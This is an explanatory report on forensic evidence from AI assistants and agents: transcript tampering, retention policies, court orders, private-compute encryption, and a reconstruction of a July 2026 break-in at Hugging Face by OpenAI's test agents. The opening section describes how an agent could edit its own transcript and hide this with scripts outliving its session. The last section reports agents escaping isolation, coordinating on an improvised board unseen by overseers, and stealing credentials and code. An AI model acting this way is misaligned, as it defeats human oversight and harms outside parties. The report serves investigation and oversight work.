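An agent with permission to change the user's files may be able to change its own transcript. In normal use, OpenClaw's agent writes memory notes in its own folder and, after setup, deletes BOOTSTRAP.md, one of the files that define its behaviour. Claude Code's transcripts are protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and an agent often runs with the same permissions as its user. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post about these transcripts, warns that an intruder could alter or delete them because Claude Code has no append-only mode and no way to detect tampering. An agent that malfunctioned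 or obeyed a planted instruction could have the same access.

Gruber and Hilgert do not report an agent editing its own transcript, and it would be hard to do without leaving a trace. The software would normally record the editing command as another tool call in the same transcript, then add the result after the command finished. To hide the edit, the agent would need something that kept running outside the session, such as a scheduled script.

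A sandbox that confines the agent's changes to a project folder would protect transcripts stored elsewhere. But users can turn such a sandbox off, for example with the "danger-full-access" setting in OpenAI's Codex.

Examiners can also compare the transcript with records that the agent's software did not write. AgentDFIR, an open-source tool that reads the files of 12 agent products, labels an action "reported" if the model only described it and "observed" if the transcript contains a tool call. The label "corroborated" requires separate evidence of the action, such as the operating system's audit log. OpenClaw's runtime logs are a weaker check because OpenClaw writes them itself and may delete them after a day. An audit log on the same computer is useful only if the agent could not alter it too, which is one reason to send tamper-evident copies to another machine while the agent works.

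## What does an AI developer keep, and what do deletion and court orders change?

If the user's device has no usable transcript, the developer may still have a readable copy. How long the developer keeps it depends on the product, the type of account and whether the conversation was flagged for review, either by a person or by an automated system.

### Personal accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic keep an ordinary saved chat until the user deletes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives no age limit, even for archived chats. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but users can choose three months, 36 months or no limit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft says the older version of its Copilot app for personal accounts also keeps chats for 18 months by default. For the new version, released in August 2026, Microsoft explains how to delete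 chats but gives no retention period.

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but the developer still keeps it for a while. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. Google keeps one for 72 hours, so if a temporary Gemini chat on Monday leads to harm that nobody notices until Friday, Google has probably deleted the ordinary copy.

Anthropic keeps some conversations much longer because it has another use for them. If a user lets the company train on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?*. It also keeps data linked to feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button, for five years. When its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. After two years, an investigator might learn that a system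 flagged the chat, but not what was in it.

Human reviewers read some Gemini chats. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps them for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Such a copy is hard to use as evidence, because an investigator can't find it by searching for the account and would struggle to prove who wrote it.

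The longer retention periods for flagged conversations are more useful for investigating misuse than accidents. A system that screens for policy breaches may flag a user who asks for help with fraud. It is less likely to flag an assistant that misreads a harmless request and deletes the wrong folder, so the developer may keep the record of that accident only for the normal period.

A developer's records can include more than the conversation. Google collects information about the steps Gemini takes to complete a task, including "model thinking steps". With some features, it also collects cookies and screen captures from a browser that Gemini operates remotely.

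### API customers, cloud agents and business accounts

Companies that build products on a model usually access it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI keeps two kinds of record about this traffic. The first is abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks, and normally last up to 30 days. The second is "application state", the data a feature saves to continue a task, which lasts for varying periods. OpenAI's Responses API, a standard way to query its models, saves each response for at least 30 days by default. OpenAI's hosted agent service keeps its state until the customer deletes it, so a saved session can outlast the abuse logs.

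OpenAI keeps neither kind of record for audio transcription. If a voice assistant uses that service and mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", OpenAI won't have the recording, so investigators can check what was said only if the deployer saved it.

Cloud agents can leave files that the user does not see in the chat. Gemini Spark, a test version of a Google agent, can work in a remote browser and on a remote computer, where it saves code and notes about its tasks. Deleting Gemini chats does not delete this data, so it may remain after the user's instructions are gone. Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, had a longer retention period than ChatGPT. AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days* reported that OpenAI could keep Operator chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them.

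On many business accounts, the employer's administrators decide how long chats are kept. OpenAI's listing in Slack's app directory gives a minimum of 90 days for workspaces. Google lets administrators choose periods such as three months, 18 months or three years, or keep conversations indefinitely. All four companies suspend deletion for a legal hold, a duty to keep records because of litigation or an investigation.

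| Service | Normal retention | Main exceptions | Policy date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | De-identified copies, security needs | Undated |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Saving one makes it an ordinary chat | Undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Set by administrators, then up to 30 days after deletion | Legal duties | June 2025 |
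| OpenAI API | Logs up to 30 days, saved data varies by feature | Longer to prevent harm | Undated, after September 2026 |
| OpenAI hosted agents | Logs up to 30 days, session state until deleted | As for the API | Undated, after September 2026 |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Training and feedback 5 years, flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years | Undated |
| Claude, business accounts | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; incognito chats up to 30 days | Feedback 5 years, flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years | Undated |
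| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text 2 years, scores 7 years, files for as long as the customer chooses | Undated |
| Gemini, saved chats | 18 months by default | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
| Gemini, temporary chats | 72 hours | Longer for security or legal reasons | 10 August 2026 |
| Gemini Spark, remote browser and computer | No stated limit, user can delete | Unaffected by deleting chats | 10 August 2026 |
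| Gemini, business accounts | Set by administrators, or 72 hours with history off | Legal duties | Undated |
| Copilot, older personal app | 18 months by default | Human review, with no opt-out | Undated |
| Copilot, new personal app | Until deleted, no stated limit | Microsoft does not train foundation models on chats | After 18 August 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, business accounts | Set by administrators | Legal holds | Undated |

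Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the retention periods for Claude's business accounts and API. Many of these pages are undated, and the companies often change their terms, so an investigator should save a copy of the relevant page early.

### After the user presses delete

Suppose the bookkeeper whose assistant paid a stranger used a personal ChatGPT account, and on 1 March she deletes the chat about the invoice. It disappears from her account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, so the text may still be on the company's servers for most of March. OpenAI tells users that its support staff cannot restore a deleted chat, but a legal demand that arrives before the permanent deletion might still make the company preserve it.

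By 31 March OpenAI should have erased the chat, unless it had already separated a de-identified copy from her account or had to keep the text for security or legal reasons. An outside investigator can't search OpenAI's servers for leftover fragments, as they could with a phone's database, and so has to rely on the company's account of what it erased.

Different rules apply to other copies. If the bookkeeper had saved the supplier's invoice to her ChatGPT file library, deleting the chat would leave the file there. If she had connected her email to ChatGPT, disconnecting it later would leave any email text in the chat until she deleted the chat, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that a customised version of ChatGPT can also send data to an outside company, which may keep it for more than 30 days.

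When a library file is deleted from a business account, it disappears from the tool that administrators use to export records, but OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to 30 more days. An administrator who gets the error "File not found in workspace" therefore knows that the file is no longer active, but can't conclude that OpenAI has erased every copy.

Anthropic deletes chats in the same two stages, removing them from view and then erasing them within 30 days. It will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in any training run already under way. This is little help to an investigator, who can't look up one person's conversation in a trained model.

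### When the developer keeps nothing

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a promise to eligible API customers that also prevents OpenAI staff from reviewing the content.

The contract deprives investigators of an independent copy they could use to check the customer's transcript for tampering. The customer's records may then be the only evidence of what the model received and wrote, and the customer may also be the party under investigation.

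Zero data retention has exceptions, so investigators should ask the developer what data it holds. OpenAI may still store data from its hosted agents, saved conversations and uploaded files. It also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. To investigate or prevent severe misuse, it can give written notice and end zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model, then keep and review the content its systems flag. It collects usage and billing data, which contain no prompts but might show that a customer was using the service.

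In 2026 the leading developers disagreed about whether their strongest models were safe to offer with zero data retention. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including for customers who had zero data retention with older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, and a system that discards each request after checking it would miss the pattern.

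*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that many customers in regulated industries objected to the requirement and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. OpenAI took the opportunity to announce a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's software looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert.

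Anthropic soon announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that alerts go to them, without Anthropic's staff needing to review the content. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still gives at least 30 days' retention as the default, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped its requirement goes a little too far. Eligible customers can have zero data retention for their own internal applications for a limited time, until the new system reaches them.

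The new systems could help investigators more than ordinary zero data retention does, because the systems need a store of past conversations. But that store belongs to the deployer, and Anthropic's software analyses only a rolling window of recent traffic. An investigator would have to ask the deployer how long it keeps the data and who can delete it.

### What the deployer can record

A company that gives its staff an AI assistant can often keep its own records, but some exist only if an administrator set them up before the incident.

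Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, produces two different records, one of which is an audit log. If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft automatically logs who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which files, emails or sites it opened. An entry can also name the model and show whether Microsoft's systems detected hidden instructions in a document. The log contains identification numbers for the prompt and response, but not their text. Microsoft says in a training course that the logs include "prompts submitted to Copilot", which could mislead an administrator into expecting the wording.

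If the bookkeeper had used Copilot, the audit log could show that Copilot opened the supplier's email just before the payment, which would help establish what information it had. The log would not show what she had asked for. Even if the entry had no warning about hidden instructions, the email could still have been harmful, because a detector can miss an attack. These logs last 180 days by default.

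The text is in the other record, a copy of Copilot prompts and responses that Microsoft keeps in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Compliance staff can find it with a legal search tool. If an employer's policy keeps messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a prompt on day 10, the prompt moves to a second hidden folder. It stays searchable until the 30 days are up, then usually for a few more days until an automatic job removes it. Permanent deletion can take up to 16 days even under a policy that deletes messages after one day, and a legal hold on the mailbox prevents it.

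An employee's screen therefore doesn't reliably show what the company still has. A chat may remain in the mailbox after it disappears from Copilot, or be gone from the mailbox while Copilot still shows it.

Staff also use assistants that their employer did not buy. Microsoft's tools can capture the text of prompts to consumer services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, but only if the employer has set up a collection policy. They record audit entries for other companies' AI apps only if the employer has turned on separate, metered billing. An employer that did neither would probably have to rely on the device, the user's account or the developer for records.

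OpenAI's larger business customers can retrieve workspace records through its Compliance API. Temporary chats are available there for 30 days, regardless of the workspace's retention period, so an employer may be able to read a chat that never appeared in the employee's history. Some files that are not in the library can expire after 48 hours, so an employer that exports records only once a week could get the conversation but miss the attachment.

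A deployer that builds its own assistant on an API can record the most, because its software usually assembles each request. It can save the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the user's words and the model's response, either in the application or at an API gateway, a server that all requests pass through. Many gateways can instead log only the time, account and size of each request. Those records would prove that an interaction took place without showing what anyone asked.

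Examiners have had little published guidance on these sources. *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (Forensic Focus, 2026) announced a guide to ChatGPT workspaces and the OpenAI API that covers which logs a company must turn on beforehand and how quickly they expire.

### The New York Times orders

A court can override a developer's deletion schedule, as one did in a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times and other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI infringed their copyright by training models on their work. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the models produced.

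On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and to store them separately. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered even chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase. A few days later, Wang refused to reconsider because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI against the value of the evidence.

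OpenAI argued that the order broke its promises to users for little benefit. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The company also objected that the plaintiffs were only speculating that the logs contained something useful. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had no part in the lawsuit.

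The argument for preserving chats was that deletion could distort the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order on 26 June 2025. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If those users deleted their chats, a sample of the surviving ones would make infringement look rarer than it was. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many users did this, and people also delete chats about their health, work or families.

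The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI had not stored. A preservation order can stop a company from deleting records, but this one did not require OpenAI to create records for those API customers.

On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from conversations that began in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

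OpenAI said later that month that it was holding a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open. The set probably starts in April because chats deleted then could still have been awaiting erasure when the order was made on 13 May. A deleted ChatGPT conversation from summer 2025 may therefore still exist, but someone investigating an unrelated incident may have difficulty getting it, since OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations.

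The dispute then moved to whether OpenAI had to hand over conversations. In January 2026, a federal judge affirmed two of Wang's rulings requiring the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. Mealey's *OpenAI Can't Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that the judge found Wang had not ignored privacy or less burdensome options.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. Logs from after that change could make the earlier system look better than it was. Similarly, if a developer quickly adds a safeguard after an agent incident, later records and tests may not show how the agent behaved during the incident.

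### How outsiders get a conversation

Someone investigating a single incident usually needs far less data than the newspapers did, and may not need a court. A cooperative user can export the account's data, and an employer can search its own workspace. Both routes work only if the user or employer hasn't permanently deleted the chat and is willing to hand over records that may count against them.

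A party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order an opponent or the developer to disclose records. A request for two days of records from one account should be much easier to defend on privacy grounds than a request for millions of strangers' chats. But the investigator must first identify the account, which may be difficult if an outside service's log shows only that an unknown agent visited.

Governments can also demand conversations from developers. Google lists legal requests from public authorities among its reasons for processing Gemini data, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions to their deletion schedules when the law requires it. In the United States, police will probably need a search warrant for the text of a conversation, as they generally do for stored messages.

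A demand to preserve data is more urgent than a request to disclose it. US states sent OpenAI a preservation demand after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The demand also has to go to the right company. When businesses use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud platform, the data covered by Anthropic's 30-day rule stays with Amazon or Google. If the letter goes only to Anthropic, the relevant copy could expire.

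## Can encryption keep an assistant's records from an investigator?

A legal demand can obtain a conversation from a company only if the company has a copy it can read. Messaging companies can run their services without a readable copy, but an AI developer needs one because its model has to process the words to answer them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical account of the system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, says that complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" for this reason.

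Most AI services therefore rely on two ordinary kinds of encryption. One protects a prompt on its way to the developer's servers, and the other protects stored chats from someone who steals a disk. The developer holds the keys in both cases, so it can still read chats and give them to the police. Apple adds that ordinary cloud services can copy text by accident. For example, a server that decrypts incoming traffic may log thousands of whole requests while engineers fix a fault. An investigator may want to ask about these troubleshooting logs as well as the records covered by the developer's retention policy.

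Apple, Meta and Google have built systems that decrypt the prompt only inside protected hardware that their own staff are not supposed to be able to inspect.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an iPhone needs a larger model, it first checks cryptographic proof of which software Apple's servers are running, a process called attestation. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running publicly listed software can open it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the text. It also creates new random storage keys every time it restarts, so anything left on its disk becomes unreadable.

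Apple's engineers cannot log in to these servers remotely, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. Only types of record that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the servers. In a privacy notice dated 14 September 2026, Apple states that it may collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the feature involved and the time taken. Apple does not link these details to the user's account, so a warrant naming a customer would probably not produce them.

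Apple also can't easily start recording one suspect's requests the way WhatsApp can start logging a user's contacts under a pen register order. It would have to change the server software and list the new version in the public log, because iPhones send requests only to servers whose software appears there. It would also struggle to direct the suspect's requests to an altered server, because the system assigns requests to servers without identifying the sender. These technical obstacles don't settle whether a court could order Apple to redesign the system.

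Apple promises to publish the software for every production release within 90 days of recording it in a log, so outside researchers can check the software for hidden logging. This helps an investigator establish what a server was built to do with a request, but not what a particular user asked.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those where an agent uses tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same privacy requirements apply there and Apple keeps control of the software. It said, however, that it was phasing in the full protections over the summer. Sending a legal demand to Google instead of Apple is therefore unlikely to produce the conversation.

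### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta uses a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) explains that the servers keep nothing between requests, so the phone has to resend the earlier messages with each new question. The server therefore receives the whole chat repeatedly, but only the phone is meant to keep it.

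Meta can export some logs from the protected servers, but a filter releases only message patterns that Meta's engineers have approved as free of user data. Other logs can record a request's identifier, the type of operation and any error. Numerical counters track system performance. These records might help show that the service was failing at a certain time, but not what the assistant told a user.

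Meta may also see a user's IP address, because some features connect the phone directly to the chosen server after setup. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for temporary conversations with its assistant. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reported that WhatsApp can tell when someone has opened the feature. If Meta keeps a record of this, investigators might be able to show that a person used the assistant on a particular evening.

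Web searches are an exception to the protection. If the model needs current information, it can send up to five queries for each prompt, each up to 100 characters long. These leave the protected server as readable text and pass through Meta to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to them, so an investigator couldn't ask the search company for all the searches one person's assistant made. But the app displays the exact query, and an investigator who found it on the phone could ask the search company whether it had received those words at that time.

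Outsiders can check less of Meta's system than of Apple's. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, logs only their hashes. If Meta handed over the system prompt it said was in use on the day of an incident, an investigator could in principle check this by hashing the prompt and comparing the result with the log.

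That check depends on a working log, and there have been doubts about this one. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), found log entries that never expired and a server image that outsiders could not reproduce. Meta's current paper describes expiry dates for every type of entry, so Meta appears to have fixed the first problem. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May and found 30 still at their first entry and 10 not yet started. This casts doubt on the outside checks at the time, but it isn't evidence that Meta could read anyone's chats.

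### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's version runs on its own AI chips. In a technical brief, Google says that only approved software can run on the protected machines and that administrators cannot access them. The system discards prompts and answers when a session ends, according to OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'*.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine selected parts of Private AI Compute in 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reported that NCC Group found the timing of traffic through the relay could, under certain conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. The flaw would not have exposed the text of a request, so it would be of little use in reconstructing a conversation. NCC Group also checked the controls on which system data can leave the machines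 and whether a crash could expose private data. Its coverage of several components, including the relay and the crash reports, was limited (NCC Group, 2025), so the review is weaker evidence about those parts.

In September 2026, Google announced that the system would get a lasting memory, which would let an assistant carry information from one device to another (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Once users have this feature, an investigator can no longer assume that Google's servers hold nothing from earlier sessions. But the memory may be a poor substitute for a transcript, because an assistant can store a fact without keeping the conversation it came from.

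### The copies that remain with the user

An assistant can have a long chat history even if the servers that process its requests store nothing. The Siri app that Apple (2026) announced in June saves conversations and synchronises them between a user's devices through iCloud. Users can set old chats to delete automatically, according to *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* (Tom's Guide). So an investigator who learns that Apple's AI servers store nothing should still look for the conversation on the user's iPhone, Mac and other devices.

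Apple devices can also produce a report of the requests they have sent to Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that on a Mac the report covers the last 15 minutes by default, or seven days if the user has chosen the longer setting. An examiner who arrives an hour after an incident could easily find it empty. The report may also omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. It includes requests that Siri passed to outside AI services, which Apple calls extensions, and these entries could lead an investigator to another company with a readable copy.

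Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026, Apple may keep transcripts from the older Siri for up to two years, and longer if staff have reviewed them. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Apple may therefore have the exact words someone said to Siri but no practical way to find them from that person's name. The device keeps its own history, which the user can delete.

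### Chats stored under the user's key

A developer can also store a chat history that it cannot decrypt. The user's device encrypts each conversation with a key that only the user controls, then uploads the encrypted copy. To continue the chat on another device, the user unlocks the key there, and the app downloads and decrypts the history. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, launched its Lumo assistant in 2025 with this kind of storage.

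Encrypting stored conversations protects only the stored copy. When the user asks the next question, the app has to send the relevant parts of the conversation to the model in a form it can process. Unless the model runs on protected hardware or on the user's device, the developer could still log the text at that point. An investigator therefore needs to find out separately what the developer stores and what its servers record while processing a request.

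Police who serve a warrant on such a company may get encrypted files and some account details. To read the chats, they would need an unlocked device, the user's password or a recovery key. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* says that even when a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to some information about each iCloud backup, including its date, size and a list of the apps in it. That list could show that the user had an AI app on their phone, even though Apple couldn't open the app's data.

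It is less clear who can decrypt conversations in the new Siri app. Apple describes their synchronisation as private, which does not necessarily mean end-to-end encrypted. The iCloud overview lists "Siri information" as end-to-end encrypted, a category that covers settings, personalisation and a small sample of requests, but the overview does not mention the app's chat history. Until Apple clarifies this, an investigator has good reason to include Siri conversations in a request to the company.

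### Reasoning that only the developer can read

With some AI agents, the user has a file containing encrypted records and the developer has the key. For example, OpenClaw's transcripts of Claude and Gemini sessions contain encrypted reasoning.

The encrypted text is there because the agent's software sends the session back to the developer after each tool call, and the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue. A developer that doesn't want to store the reasoning, or show it to the customer in full, can encrypt it and have the customer's software return it with the next request. In 2025 OpenAI began offering this to API customers with zero data retention. Its servers decrypt the returned reasoning, use it for that request and then discard the readable text.

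Anthropic calls the field that holds this data a "signature", and Google calls it a "thought signature". Only the developer can check the field, and it relates to the model's output, not to the rest of the file. It therefore doesn't prove that the whole transcript is genuine, although the name could suggest that to an examiner.

In the bookkeeper's case, the readable summary might show that the assistant found the invoice and prepared the payment. The full reasoning might also show that the account number in the email differed from the one in the assistant's notes. An examiner with only the summary could not tell whether the model had detected the difference. If the records contain no reasoning, the examiner may be able to learn why from the session's settings. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw records how much thinking the user had configured the model to do.

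The encrypted text on the laptop may outlast the developer's own logs, which for API customers often expire after 30 days. Under zero data retention, it could be the only copy of the full reasoning. The developer might be able to decrypt the text if it still has the right key, so an examiner should preserve the field unchanged and contact the developer early. This gives the developer a lot of control over the evidence, which is awkward if its model is suspected of causing the harm. An outside expert would have to observe the decryption or trust the developer's account of the result.

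### Privacy and lost evidence

Part of the case for these systems is that people want help with health, relationships and money without giving a company access to the conversation, as Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, argued when Incognito Chat launched. Keeping no chats also improves security. Criminals try to steal administrators' passwords because those accounts can often open everyone's data, but they can't steal chats the company doesn't keep. A court also couldn't make the company preserve millions of uninvolved users' conversations, as one did with OpenAI in the New York Times case.

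Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, agrees that questions to an AI should remain private. But he told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that users must place "a great deal of trust" in the assistant not to mislead them. OpenAI and Google have both faced lawsuits over deaths. If neither the user nor Meta can retrieve a chat, it may be impossible to establish whether it contributed to a death.

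Cathcart answered that Incognito Chat would handle only text at first and would refuse requests that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal. Those precautions may prevent some harm, but when they fail, they don't help anyone find out what happened. Meta also designed Private Processing so that the company cannot learn the results of any automated checks that classify what users type. The system could block a dangerous request without creating the kind of flagged copy that Anthropic may keep for two years.

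The loss of evidence affects some people more than others. A user who immediately notices bad advice can take a screenshot, but if a user dies after a conversation, the family may find nothing on the phone. Meta could also lose out. If someone published a fabricated screenshot of a harmful answer, the company would have no log to disprove it.

One compromise is to let users keep the record. WhatsApp can already generate a report on the phone that includes what the user sent to Private Processing, the response, the time and proof of which software handled the request. This could give an investigator much of what a developer's log would contain, without Meta holding a copy. However, the feature is off by default, and the report omits messages that are no longer available when the user creates it. In its paper, Meta lists summaries and writing suggestions as the types of request the report covers,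 so the report may not preserve a full Incognito Chat.

The report is also weaker evidence of the conversation than of the server, because Cloudflare's signature covers the identity of the server's software but not the words that the user and the model exchanged. Somebody could therefore alter the exported text without invalidating the signature. Meta could address this by having the protected server sign a hash of each request and response for the phone to store. A family or court that obtained the file could then check the text without Meta having kept a copy. This would still work only if the user had turned the feature on and not deleted the file, which is a serious weakness when the user is the person under investigation.

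## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reconstructed?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each AI agent to work alone, without open internet access, but some got online and exchanged messages on a board they had improvised on an internal OpenAI service. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets there, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

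Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards. These were internal research agents, so investigators had no consumer's phone or laptop to examine. OpenAI ran the agents, so it held nearly all the records of what they read and wrote. Hugging Face held records of what they did on its systems, and other traces of OpenAI's agents were on public websites.

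### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face detected the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company had AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity, all in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

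The log showed what the attacker had done but not which model was behind it, as is common with an outside service's records. Hugging Face suggested that it was either a commercial model whose user had bypassed its restrictions or an open-weight model that had none. It did not suggest that a developer was testing its own unreleased model.

A fuller report followed on 27 July. Its daily counts, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, add up to about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July. The timeline begins two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it probably draws on more than those servers' logs.

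The account of the damage had changed since the first notice, although the total had hardly changed. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and the later report added detail on internal access and customer content. Dubach also warns against reading too much into negative findings. Even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction, data may have left by a route they did not cover.

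### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour weeks before it understood that evidence. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a run of the same security test and found agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The service failed on 4 July, prompting a second investigation. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

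OpenAI didn't learn from Hugging Face's announcement that its own agents were responsible either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about activity inside OpenAI, with nothing to suggest a link to Hugging Face.

An account at a third company, where the agents had been storing files, linked the two companies' investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from that account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, which made the link much stronger. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.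 The server name could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but it is unclear whether its investigators had noticed it before OpenAI called.

OpenAI could then use its own records to trace the behaviour much further back than Hugging Face's servers would have allowed. Those records showed that an agent in a training run on 12 May had left a note asking others for a file it couldn't reach.

To stop the agents, OpenAI's responders reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding others, which normally erases any evidence that hasn't been copied. They arranged to preserve the public files in the outside storage account before removing them.

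### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could examine in six days. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.

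| Visit | Transcripts available | What the visit added |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in | A first version of the report |
| 5–6 August | The same set | Answers about how OpenAI had assembled the data, more experiments, estimated times for individual actions |
| 15–16 August | Another 1,196, overlapping with the first set | Nearly all the agents that had used the main message board |

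The third visit made the biggest difference. A set of transcripts chosen for signs of a break-in can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not what share of the agents on the message board did so. OpenAI chose the later set with a simpler search for transcripts that mentioned the board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' full reasoning traces.

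The team's other main source was a copy of the message board from 20 July. The storage area held about 20 million files and folders, and about 1.2 million of them had names starting with the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. After piecing the fragments together, the team had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items that it had not fully sorted.

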